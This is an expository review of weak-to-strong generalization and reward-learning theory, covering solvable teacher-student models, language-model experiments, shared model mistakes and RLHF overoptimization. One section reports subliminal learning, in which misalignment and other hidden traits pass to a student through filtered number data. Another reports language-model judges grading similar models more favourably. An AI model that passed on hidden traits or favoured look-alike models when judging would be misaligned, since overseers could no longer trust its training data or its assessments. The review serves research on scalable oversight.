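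The supervisor is a small network that has already learned one of the tasks. The student generates its own training inputs, nearly all of them within the subspace for that task, and the supervisor scores them. The training algorithm limits each score z to a small range and replaces it with z·eᶻ, a label transformation of the kind that lowers the information exponent. For the even link functions the theorem covers, the transformed scores correlate with the square of θ·x, so the student's overlap with θ grows in proportion to its current value and doesn't stall near zero.

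Awano and Suzuki prove that the student then needs about s^(3/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors, and that the input dimension d has no further effect. In their simulation, d is 1,024, s is 128 and the link is a Hermite polynomial of degree 4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the student would need about 1,400 examples, while ordinary one-pass training on the correct labels, with inputs from all 1,024 dimensions, would need about a billion.

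The exponent would be 1 instead of 3/2 if every input lay in the task's subspace. The theorem allows a small fraction of inputs, below about 1/√s, to fall outside it. Each of these can push the student's weights far in a wrong direction, so the proof uses smaller steps and needs more of them.

The student also keeps its other skills. Awano and Suzuki assume that each task has its own group of hidden units. Inputs from one task's subspace barely affect units that point mostly outside it. The proof also requires every other task to have more units than the trained task, or a smaller weight in the reward. In ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, units for a similar task start closer to the new direction than the new task's own units, so they reach it first and lose their original function.

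The simulation had two tasks whose directions overlapped by 0.3. After 10,000 steps of training on the supervisor's scores, the units for the trained task that started with enough overlap had reached an overlap of about 0.95 with its direction, and the units for the other task had barely moved. Ordinary fine-tuning had not finished learning the trained task after 20 million steps, and by then units for the other task had reached an overlap of about 0.8 with the wrong direction.

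The theorem supports using a pretrained model's own outputs as training inputs, since they concentrate on the directions that matter. It is not evidence that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the two procedures differ in their inputs and in how they transform the labels. Awano and Suzuki describe the difference as purely algorithmic. Correct labels on the same inputs, with the same transformation, would presumably do at least as well.

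Several assumptions carry the proof:

- The supervisor is already very good at its task. Its errors must be at most of order 1/√s, which for s = 128 means an overlap with the task's direction of roughly 0.91 or more, ignoring constants.
- The student's subspace contains the task's direction, and almost all the inputs it generates lie in that subspace.
- The link function is an even polynomial, and the inputs are Gaussian within the subspace.
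- The student's hidden units are already divided into groups by task.

The theorem guarantees that the student reaches the supervisor's level of error on the supervisor's own task, but not that it does better. The student's advantage is that it retains the directions of other tasks, which the specialized supervisor never learned. This doesn't yet guarantee a better reward model, because the analysis leaves out the output weights. Fitting them to the supervisor's scores by ridge regression would drive the weights for the other tasks to zero, since the scores carry no information about those tasks. Awano and Suzuki suggest penalizing changes to the output weights as a possible remedy.

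*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) gives the student a better architecture instead of prior knowledge. The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, the student is a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU units, and the data contain signals of varying difficulty. Early stopping also improves this student when data are abundant, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on fixed features.

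### What each model takes as given

| Model | Why the supervisor errs | What the student has in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace example | Its weights point in a partly wrong direction | A small subspace that contains the target |
| Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette | It has too few hidden units | Many more units, and a target that it learns before most of the errors |
| Moniri and Hassani, ordinary penalty | It has few noisy labels and too small a penalty | A better penalty |
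| Moniri and Hassani, pretrained direction | It has few noisy labels | A direction close to the target |
| Ildiz and colleagues | It lacks the low-variance features | All the features, but few examples |
| Wu and colleagues | It has few noisy labels and poor tuning | A well-chosen penalty and width |
| Awano and Suzuki | It knows only one task | A subspace for each task, other skills and a choice of inputs |
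| *From Linear to Nonlinear* | It is linear | A nonlinear architecture |

In each of these models, the modeller assumes the student has an advantage and then calculates how much it helps. None of them explains why a real student's prior knowledge should favour the target over the supervisor's mistakes. Such a preference is plausible when the mistakes are random or come from limited width, because these errors spread over a very large number of directions. It is less plausible for errors that many people share. A language model learns largely from human-written text, so the directions it learns easily probably include common human misconceptions as well as the truth.

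The fraction f from the subspace example is a simple way to express this concern. On tasks with trustworthy labels, one can calculate f from the error rates of the supervisor and the student. If the supervisor errs on 20.5% of inputs and the student on 7.4%, f is about 0.1. If the student instead errs on 18%, f is about 0.7, which means the student can learn most of the supervisor's error. But oversight matters most on tasks without trustworthy labels, and f could be higher there because people are more likely to make the same mistakes on questions that none of them can check.

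## Checking the weak-supervisor results on language models

The solvable models assume that the student has an advantage. In a language model, that advantage has to come from pretraining, and only experiments can show whether pretraining provides it. Experiments can also test more specific predictions, for instance that a student first improves and later starts to copy its supervisor's errors.

### The first experiments

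Burns and colleagues ran the first large test in 2023, with models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. For each task they trained a small model on correct labels, let it label new examples and fine-tuned a larger model on the result. They measured the *performance gap recovered*,

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy),

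where the ceiling is the accuracy that the larger model reaches with correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 100% means the weak labels cost nothing.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A loss that rewards confident predictions: from about 25% to nearly 80% at the largest gap |
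| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward model | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Fine-tuning the student on the task's text, without labels, beforehand |

Reward modelling did worst, and the experiments don't show why. Accuracies on this task lay between about 60% and 72%, so a PGR of 10% is roughly one percentage point. Disagreement among the human raters who supplied the test labels can't explain the low PGR by itself, because random flips in the test labels shrink the numerator and denominator of PGR by the same factor. Another possible reason, based on the theory, is that the student has little that favours the target over the supervisor's errors if pretraining doesn't make the preferences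 of ChatGPT's raters easy to learn, as it may for sentiment or logical entailment. Unlabelled fine-tuning helped, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

As predicted, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the reward model's accuracy often rose at first and then dropped well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student was learning the supervisor's errors rather than memorizing examples, since it had not yet seen any example twice. The effect was much smaller than in the wide-network model, where stopping early cut the error more than tenfold. Stopping at the best moment, which requires correct labels to identify, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks.

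Larger students also reproduced their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students, even though they were trained to imitate it. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human supervision may be harder. A future model will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors. The students in these experiments were also pretrained on a great deal of human-level text, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to elicit.

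### Pretraining as a warm start

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to put pretraining into a solvable model. The target is a single-index model with an information exponent of at least 3, and the inputs are Gaussian but vary more along one direction than along the others. The supervisor has the same link function as the target, but its weight vector overlaps only partly with the target's. The student trains on the supervisor's labels by one-pass gradient descent, with a number of examples proportional to the dimension d.

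With this many examples, a student that starts from random weights learns nothing, even from correct labels, because the initial search takes far more than order d examples. Pretraining gives the student a better starting point by setting its initial weight vector to the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this direction is close enough to the target's, the student starts where the slope of the loss points roughly towards the target.

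Let D² be the squared distance between the student's and the target's weight vectors, both of length 1. After t examples per dimension, in the high-dimensional limit, Yao and colleagues prove that its expected value is at most

(2 − 2τ)·e^(−δμt) + (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)·(1 − e^(−δμt)).

Here τ is the overlap at the edge of the region, δ sets the step size, μ measures how strongly the loss curves near the target, G measures the noise in the gradients, and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can shift the slope. The first term shrinks during training and the second grows to a fixed level. Yao and colleagues interpret this as fast improvement followed by saturation at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

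The bound is weaker than this reading suggests. The loss on the supervisor's labels has its minimum, and so zero slope, at the supervisor's own weights. Substituting those weights into the inequality behind the theorem shows that, for a supervisor inside the region, φ/μ is at least the supervisor's distance from the target. The floor is therefore at least twice the square of that distance. So the theorem guarantees that the student stays near the target, but it guarantees an advantage only over a supervisor outside the region. It is unclear whether such a supervisor can satisfy the theorem's limit on bias.

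The proof also covers only a small region, with a radius between 0.6° and 6.1° for three common activation functions. A perceptron 6.1° from its target classifies 96.6% of inputs correctly, so the proof applies only when pretraining has almost solved the task. In simulations, the region extended to about 50°.

In the simulations, students that started with an overlap of 0.7 or more quickly overtook their supervisor and levelled off, then drifted slowly back towards its level with further training. One that started at 0.1 never overtook it. A simpler case shows that the gain comes from the student's and supervisor's errors partly cancelling. If the inputs vary equally in every direction and the training steps are small, the student's weight vector moves along the arc from its starting point to the supervisor's weight vector. Suppose both ends of the arc have an overlap of 0.8 with the target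 and their errors point in unrelated directions. Halfway along, the overlap is 0.88. For a perceptron, the error falls from 20.5% to 15.5% at that point, then returns to 20.5% at the end of the arc.

Yao and colleagues then tested weak-to-strong generalization at 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, two openly documented language models. The supervisors were models from the same two families with about a billion parameters each. The students learned to predict preferences in a single pass over two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. At early checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, the students failed to beat their supervisors. Student accuracy rose with further pretraining, then fluctuated around a steady level.

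This pattern resembles the theory but gives the proposed mechanism little support. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on top. Fitting such a layer with a standard loss is a convex problem, so it has no flat region where a random start could get stuck and no information exponent to overcome. The checkpoints differed in the quality of their frozen features, and better features help a linear layer wherever the labels come from.

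Their supporting evidence has the same weakness. A linear probe's accuracy on each checkpoint predicted the student's accuracy well (R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data), and better than the pretraining loss did. But the probe and the student are both linear classifiers on the same features. In addition, the bound describes saturation during fine-tuning, while the experiment shows it over the course of pretraining. A sharper test would fine-tune all the weights from each checkpoint and measure whether the number of labels needed falls as expected from a warm start.

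The experiment shows that a student needs good pretrained features before it can beat a weak supervisor. Yao and colleagues call the change a phase transition, but they tested only one student size per family, so they could not check whether it becomes sharper in larger models.

### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

In nearly all the solvable models, the student is tested on the same kind of inputs it was trained on, but a deployed reward model also receives other kinds. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others from the same broad category, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised a Llama model with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised a Qwen model with 8 billion. The supervisor learned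 from half of each training set, using the original labels, and then relabelled the other half for the student.

Le and colleagues report that success on the source dataset often does not transfer to other datasets. With ordinary fine-tuning, for example, the Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 3.1 percentage points on that dataset but only matched it on the RAIL dataset. Their results are less discouraging when averaged over all the dataset pairs.

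| Student | Average gain over supervisor, same dataset | Average gain over supervisor, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Llama, anchored | 3.3 points | 4.2 points |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | −0.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Qwen, anchored | 1.3 points | 2.7 points |

The students' lead over their supervisors did not shrink on unfamiliar data, but their accuracy fell further below the ceiling. With ordinary fine-tuning, they were 1.0 point short of it on the source dataset and 6.4 points short on the others. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those 6.4 points to weak supervision. Students trained on correct labels from the source dataset would also have lost the remaining 5.2, so most of the shortfall comes from the change of dataset.

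The anchored students in the table had an extra loss term that penalized changes in the last layer's responses relative to a frozen copy of the pretrained model. This cut the part of the deficit due to weak supervision from 1.15 points to 0.23. The method keeps the student close to its pretrained state, much as early stopping does. Le and colleagues compared it with other ways of restricting fine-tuning, using the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets. The figures are gains over the supervisor in percentage points.

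| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Early stopping on the source data | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Anchored responses | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every restriction shown helped, which agrees with the theory's central claim that a student gains by not fitting the weak labels fully. But anchoring isn't reliable. The anchored Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 ended 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it matched its supervisor. The weakest of the three penalties that Le and colleagues tried worked best, so an even weaker one might work better.

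PGR is a poor measure here because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is so small. Dividing the reported gains by the reported PGRs shows that the gap was at most about 5.3 points. For the Qwen models on Anthropic Helpful it was 0.26 points, so a gain of 1.7 points gives a PGR of 660%. With gaps this small, we can learn little from the experiment about a student far more capable than its supervisor.

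### Shared mistakes

The gain along the arc depends on the student and the supervisor having unrelated errors. If their error directions have a correlation of 0.5, the student's lowest error in that example is 18.3% instead of 15.5%. If they make the same errors, the student's error stays at 20.5% along the whole arc.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are. Raw agreement is misleading, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Their measure, CAPA, is

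(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement depends on both models' accuracies. CAPA uses the models' full probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. It is 0 for models with unrelated errors and rises as their errors coincide.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more from weak supervision on the tasks where they differed more from their supervisor. The theory predicts this, but the evidence is a correlation. Students may also know more about the tasks where they differ from their supervisor, which could explain the larger gains.

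Goel and colleagues also found that, among leading models available by early 2025, mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. This and the finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisor's errors can both hold, because Burns and colleagues compared each student with a much smaller model, while the trend in CAPA covers popular models in general. Together, the results suggest that a supervisor close to the student in ability makes fewer errors but shares more of them with the student.

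Shared mistakes also affect models that act as judges. Goel and colleagues asked nine language models to grade other models' answers to 8,707 questions without giving them an answer key. The judges gave higher grades to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and grade remained significant after controlling for the answering model's accuracy (0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge).

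### Removing the supervisor's errors by subtraction

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to match a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the larger model scored 56.7% before this training and the smaller one scored 51.3%. After training, the larger model scored about 50%, close to its supervisor, as the theory predicts for a student that fits its supervisor's labels fully.

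The small model had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Feng and colleagues therefore tried to transfer only the improvement. For each possible next step in the student's own reasoning, they calculated

log(probability under the small model after reinforcement learning) − log(probability before it).

The student then learned to favour steps for which this difference was positive, with a penalty for moving too far from its own starting point. Errors the small model made both before and after its training largely cancel in the subtraction. The 7-billion-parameter student rose to 63.1%, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Both were already well above the small model.

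This is the clearest case here of a weak model improving a stronger one, but the supervision was strong, because the small model was trained on correct answers and only passed that signal on. If it had been trained on fallible human ratings instead, the difference would contain the raters' biases, and the subtraction would not remove them. The students are also far smaller than the current leading models.

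### Traits that the labels do not mention

So far the student could learn only what the labels express, right or wrong. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a student can also pick up traits unrelated to the content of its training data. They call this *subliminal learning*.

In one experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every output that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In another experiment, the supervisor was a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. A student trained only on numbers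 from this supervisor gave misaligned answers to harmless questions almost 10% of the time, while students of aligned supervisors stayed below 1%. When the training data was instead the misaligned supervisor's filtered solutions to school mathematics problems, the rate was about 8%.

The trait passed reliably only between models with the same initial weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share theirs, transmitted traits to each other, but GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions did not. Showing a model the same numbers in its prompt, without training, had no effect. Both findings count against the idea that the numbers contain a subtle reference to owls.

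Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why it matters that the supervisor and student start from the same weights. Suppose the supervisor takes a small gradient step Δ from those weights to reduce some loss. On any input, its outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative. The student therefore moves in a direction that reduces the supervisor's loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever the inputs are. If the two networks start from different weights, their outputs already differ for reasons unrelated to Δ, and that difference dominates the student's step.

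**The kernel explanation.** Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier. The supervisor learned to recognize handwritten digits. The student was trained on images of pure noise to match only some extra outputs of the supervisor that play no part in recognizing digits, yet it became good at recognizing them. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. When both networks start from the same weights and the supervisor takes one training step, the change in the student's digit outputs is the direction that reduces the digit loss, multiplied by a matrix of the form MMᵀ, which can shrink that direction but not reverse it.

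M depends on how similarly the shared layers respond to a digit and to a noise image, which leads to two further predictions. Having only a few extra outputs should limit what passes through, and noise should work better than structured images because it excites every direction in the shared layers. Li and colleagues confirmed both predictions in the digit experiment but didn't test them on language models.

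One step is far from a full training run, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a follow-up on the digit task, reports that the student's steps stay aligned with the trait during longer training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a rival account, which treats the supervisor as essentially a random network that turns a bias into a meaningless shift in the numbers. In this account, only a student with the same internal structure can recover the bias from that shift. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect.

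*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, the method used for most fine-tuning of open models. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can contain. In experiments on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a student whose supervisor loved wolves mentioned them 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. Fine-tuning all the weights removed the effect. At rank 32, the rate also fell from 50% to 13% when the evaluation left out the standard system prompt that the student had seen in training.

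Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reached a compatible conclusion using a different method. The instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the trait. In their language-model experiments, the student acquired the trait only with both low-rank training and an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. Plain gradient descent failed because a few very large gradients drowned out the signal.

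The theorem therefore explains less of the language-model effect than it seems to. It covers plain gradient descent on all the weights, and the open language models showed no transmission under those conditions. Its guarantee concerns the direction of the student's step, not its size, so the effect can exist but be too small to notice. This objection isn't conclusive, because the digit experiment doesn't depend on LoRA. It is unclear whether the GPT-4.1 results do, since OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

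For oversight, the main risk arises when a developer uses one version of a model to label data for another version that started from the same initial weights. A human supervisor doesn't share initial weights with the student, and a smaller model usually doesn't either.

### What soft labels give away

A student can learn more from a supervisor than intended, even without shared initialization, if the supervisor provides probabilities, or *soft labels*, instead of choices. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a supervisor on random labels, which follow no rule and can only be memorized. They then trained a student on the supervisor's soft labels for part of the data and tested it on the rest. A student trained on the original labels can do no better than chance on this held-out data.

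For a linear classifier, the result follows from counting equations and unknowns. A supervisor with d weights can memorize random two-way labels for up to about 2d examples, the storage capacity of the perceptron. Each soft label gives the exact value of the supervisor's weighted sum for one input, which is one linear equation in d unknowns. With d = 1,600, a supervisor can memorize random labels for 3,000 examples. A student trained on soft labels for 2,400 of those examples has more equations than unknowns, so it can solve for the supervisor's weights and reproduce the labels of the other 600.

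Behrens and Zdeborová found the same leakage in small nonlinear networks and, to some degree, in a GPT-2 model trained on random sequences. They also trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113. The outcome depended on the temperature, which controls how much of the supervisor's uncertainty the soft labels keep. At a high temperature, students of a supervisor that had only memorized its examples recovered memorized examples that the students had never seen, but didn't discover the rule of addition, even with five times the supervisor's training. At a low temperature, where the labels contain almost nothing beyond the supervisor's chosen answers, a student with enough data could discover the rule and outperform its supervisor.

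Soft labels thus make a supervisor easier to copy, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues used them for the language tasks, and Le and colleagues for preferences. Human raters usually report only a choice, so experiments with soft labels may overstate how quickly a student would learn their errors.

### Predictions and outcomes

| Prediction | Main assumption | Outcome on language models |
|---|---|---|
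| The student beats its supervisor | It learns the target more easily than the supervisor's errors | Common on language tasks, but only about 10% of the gap on reward modelling (Burns and colleagues) |
| The student improves, then copies errors | It can represent those errors | Seen when the supervisor is much smaller (Burns and colleagues); close imitation lowered a stronger model to about its supervisor's level (Feng and colleagues) |
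| Pretraining provides a necessary warm start | A hard single-index target and gradient descent on all directions | Gains appear during pretraining, but the test trained only a linear layer (Yao and colleagues) |
| Staying close to the pretrained model helps | Pretraining favours the target | Usually true, with exceptions; most of the loss on new datasets has another cause (Le and colleagues) |
| Shared errors reduce the gain | The student's and supervisor's errors otherwise partly cancel | Smaller gains where models are more alike, from correlational evidence (Goel and colleagues) |
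| Imitation passes on unrelated traits | Shared initial weights and one small gradient step | Found in GPT-4.1 models (Cloud and colleagues); in open models only with low-rank training (Nief and colleagues; Blank and colleagues) |
| Soft labels reveal what the supervisor memorized | Enough labels to determine the supervisor's function | Exact recovery in linear models and small transformers, partial in GPT-2 (Behrens and Zdeborová) |

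## Modelling a learned reward and the policy trained on it

Developers use a reward model to train a language model, which is called the *policy* in reinforcement learning. A theory of reward learning therefore has to explain how errors in the learned reward affect the policy's behaviour.

### Learning from comparisons

The standard model of a rater's choice is the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers to a prompt have rewards r and r′, the rater prefers the first with probability σ(r − r′), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). A reward difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged.

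When a reward model is linear in a language model's features, the input is again the difference Δ between two answers' feature vectors, and the target is a hidden direction w\*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, fitting the student is logistic regression. The feature vector has 4,096 components in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3, so 40,000 comparisons give about ten per dimension for LLaMA 7B and three for GPT-3.

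The length of w\* determines how consistent the raters are. Suppose the components of Δ are independent Gaussian numbers and w\*·Δ has variance 1. Raters then pick the worse answer 32.5% of the time. A Hebbian student reaches an overlap of

R = 1/√(1 + 5.86/α)

with α comparisons per dimension. At α = 10 the overlap is 0.79 and the student puts 21% of pairs in the wrong order, already fewer than the raters do. At α = 100 it is 0.97 and 7.6%.

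As with any noisy supervisor, this improvement relies on the errors being random. If raters favour long answers, so does w\*.

### When the link between reward and choice is unknown

Real choices may not follow the logistic curve σ. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) replaces σ with an unknown increasing function and shows that the problem is still a single-index model.

The derivation starts from the policy that developers want. It maximizes average reward while staying within a set distance of a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this training. If the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the best policy is

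π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β),

where x is the prompt, y the answer and β a temperature set by the permitted distance. Solving for the reward gives β·log(π\*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. The probability of preferring y to y′ is therefore Ψ(t), with

t = log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − log[π\*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)].

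The unknown link Ψ absorbs β. The prompt and both answers affect the choice only through the single number t. Unlike w\*·x in the earlier single-index models, t can be any function the language model can represent, so the information exponent does not directly apply.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, assumes that Ψ is logistic. If it isn't, the fit can rank answers wrongly. Under one of the links in Kallus's experiments, raters barely notice small differences in reward. They prefer the better answer 56% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, 92% if they differ by 1.9 and 94% if they differ by 2. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 1.9, and the data compare A with B, B with C, and A with D. A logistic fit with unlimited data puts C only 0.48 above A, because it adds the small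 steps from A to B and from B to C, but it puts D 2.39 above A. It therefore ranks D far above C, although C is better.

Comparing A directly with C would expose the problem. If raters prefer B to A and C to B equally often, the reward gap between A and C must be twice each smaller gap. So if those two preferences are 56% and raters prefer C to A 94% of the time, a 94% preference corresponds to twice the reward difference of a 56% preference. Kallus proves that sufficiently rich comparisons among three or more answers determine the rewards up to scale. The scale doesn't matter, because the permitted KL divergence fixes it.

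This failure does not appear in the simplest teacher-student model. With a linear reward and Gaussian differences that vary equally in every direction, the average of the choice multiplied by the difference points along w\* for every increasing link. With enough data, logistic regression also finds this direction. A modeller who used only this case would conclude that using the wrong link is harmless.

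Kallus proposes three ways to train a policy without assuming a link: fitting an arbitrary increasing link together with the policy, estimating the link by regressing the choices on t, and ranking whole comparisons against each other. For the second and third, Kallus proves rates at which the policy's error falls, provided that the network can represent the optimal policy and the comparisons cover the answers that the reference model gives. The policy has no guarantee on answers outside that range, just as a reward model has none on a new dataset.

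In a synthetic test with 1,000 comparisons, the regression method did best throughout. DPO and the ranking method both got worse as the true link function moved away from the logistic curve, the ranking method because its practical version uses a logistic loss.

Kallus ran one small language-model test, sampling two answers from Qwen3-0.6B for each of 5,000 prompts, scoring them with an existing reward model and generating artificial choices from the scores. DPO again deteriorated under non-logistic links, and the ranking method was the most stable alternative. Because the test had only four repetitions, Kallus recommends reading the result only qualitatively. It confirms that a wrong link can hurt a language model, but it doesn't measure how far human choices depart from the logistic curve, because the experimenter chose the link.

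### From an error in the reward to a worse policy

For a linear reward, the effect on the policy takes one line to calculate. Suppose the reference model's outputs have Gaussian features with variance 1 in every direction. Multiplying their distribution by exp(w·x/β) shifts its mean by w/β and changes nothing else. If w\* has length 1, the policy's gain in true reward is then

R·√(2·KL).

A reward model with an overlap of 0.79 therefore yields 79% of the possible gain at every KL divergence, even though it misorders 21% of pairs. Optimizing the learned reward harder never reduces the true reward in this model, so a model of overoptimization needs another ingredient.

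*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a neural network learns a nonlinear reward. The input x is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers that stands for a prompt and a response from the reference model. The true reward is f(θ\*·x), where θ\* is a hidden direction and f is a polynomial with an upper bound. Each label is a score equal to the true reward plus bounded noise, so the theory does not cover comparisons or the problem of the link function that comes with them.

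The student is a two-layer network, and its training has two stages. In the first, only the hidden units' directions change, by one-pass gradient descent in which each example has weight exp(y/β₁), where y is its score. The leading part of the gradient then contains the score as

y·exp(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + y³/(2β₁²) + …

This is another label transformation that lowers the information exponent. The sum contains every power of the score, and for a polynomial f at least one power has information exponent k\*, the generative exponent. Let I be the lowest such power. Its contribution shrinks as β₁^(−(I−1)), so a high temperature weakens the signal. If the temperature is too low, a few high-scoring examples dominate before the student has found the direction.

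The main theorem says that there is a threshold for β₁, independent of d, above which a constant fraction of the hidden units find θ\*. Up to constants and logarithms, escaping the random start takes

β₁^(2(I−1))·d^max(k\*−1, 1)

examples, and reaching an overlap of 1 − ε takes another β₁^(2(I−1))·d/ε². Since k\* is 1 or 2 for polynomials, both counts are proportional to d. The theorem gives no value for the threshold.

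For example, f(z) = −z⁴ + 6z² − 3 has a maximum of 6, an information exponent of 4, k\* = 2 and I = 2. In 1,000 dimensions, ordinary one-pass training needs on the order of a billion examples. The weighted version needs about 1,000·β₁² examples to escape the random start, then 100,000·β₁² to reach an overlap of 0.9 and 10 million·β₁² to reach 0.99. According to these upper bounds, the weighted version uses most of its examples to refine the direction.

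In the second stage, the student keeps its hidden directions fixed and fits its output weights by weighted ridge regression on T₂ new examples. The policy then multiplies the reference distribution by exp(r̂/β₂), where r̂ is the learned reward. Higuchi and colleagues measure how much true reward this policy loses relative to a policy that uses the true reward at a chosen temperature β\*, and they split this loss into three parts.

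- **Temperature.** Near a maximum where f curves like a parabola, a policy with the true reward falls short of the best possible reward by about β/2. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore gains 0.05.
- **Truncation.** The proof cuts off inputs far from the origin, which adds a term of at most order β₂.
- **Learning.** This part is at most 2MD/β₂ times the root-mean-square error of r̂, where M is the largest absolute reward in the allowed region. D measures how poorly the weighted training data cover the policies between the ideal one and the learned one.

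A lower β₂ thus improves the first part but amplifies errors in the learned reward. The learning error is an average that gives more weight to inputs with high rewards and is unaffected by constant shifts, which do not change the policy. Under label weighting, the student weights each example by exp(y/β₂). For a parabolic maximum, halving β₂ multiplies the sampling part of the bound by 2.6. This part falls only as T₂^(−1/4), so offsetting the increase takes about 45 times as many examples, even if D stays the same.

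A more realistic method weights examples by a proxy reward instead of the observed scores. Its bound can worsen much faster as β₂ falls, depending on m, the dimension of the space spanned by θ\* and the hidden units' directions. For m = 10, halving β₂ can multiply the sampling part by 11, and offsetting that would take about 16,000 times as many examples. In the version Higuchi and colleagues prove, the proxy is poor because it still has its random initial output weights.

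They see this amplification as a statistical mechanism behind overoptimization. The bounds make that plausible, but a growing upper bound does not prove that true reward falls. The main text reports no experiments.

### Reward only when every decision is right

Many current language models learn from a check on the final answer instead of a learned reward. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a solvable model of such training. The student is a perceptron that makes T yes-or-no decisions per episode, each on a new Gaussian input. A target perceptron defines the right decisions. In the main case, the student receives a reward only if all T decisions are right, and it gets no signal about which ones were wrong.

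If each of the T decisions in an episode is right with probability P, the episode succeeds with probability P^T. When T = 10, a student with 60% accuracy succeeds in about 0.6% of episodes, and a random student succeeds in about 0.1% (1 in 1,024).

After a success, the student adds each input, multiplied by its own decision, to its weights with step size η₁. After a failure, it can subtract them with step size η₂, which acts as a penalty. Patel and colleagues derive two equations, one for the student's alignment with the target and one for the length of its weight vector. If the length stays fixed, they reduce to a single equation for the overlap R:

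dR/dt = [(η₁ + η₂)/√(2π)]·(1 − R²)·P^(T−1) − (R/2T)·[η₁²P^T + η₂²(1 − P^T)],

where P = 1 − arccos(R)/π and t counts episodes per dimension. The first term is the useful signal. It contains P^(T−1) because a correct decision earns a reward only if the other T − 1 are also correct. The second term comes from the random part of each step.

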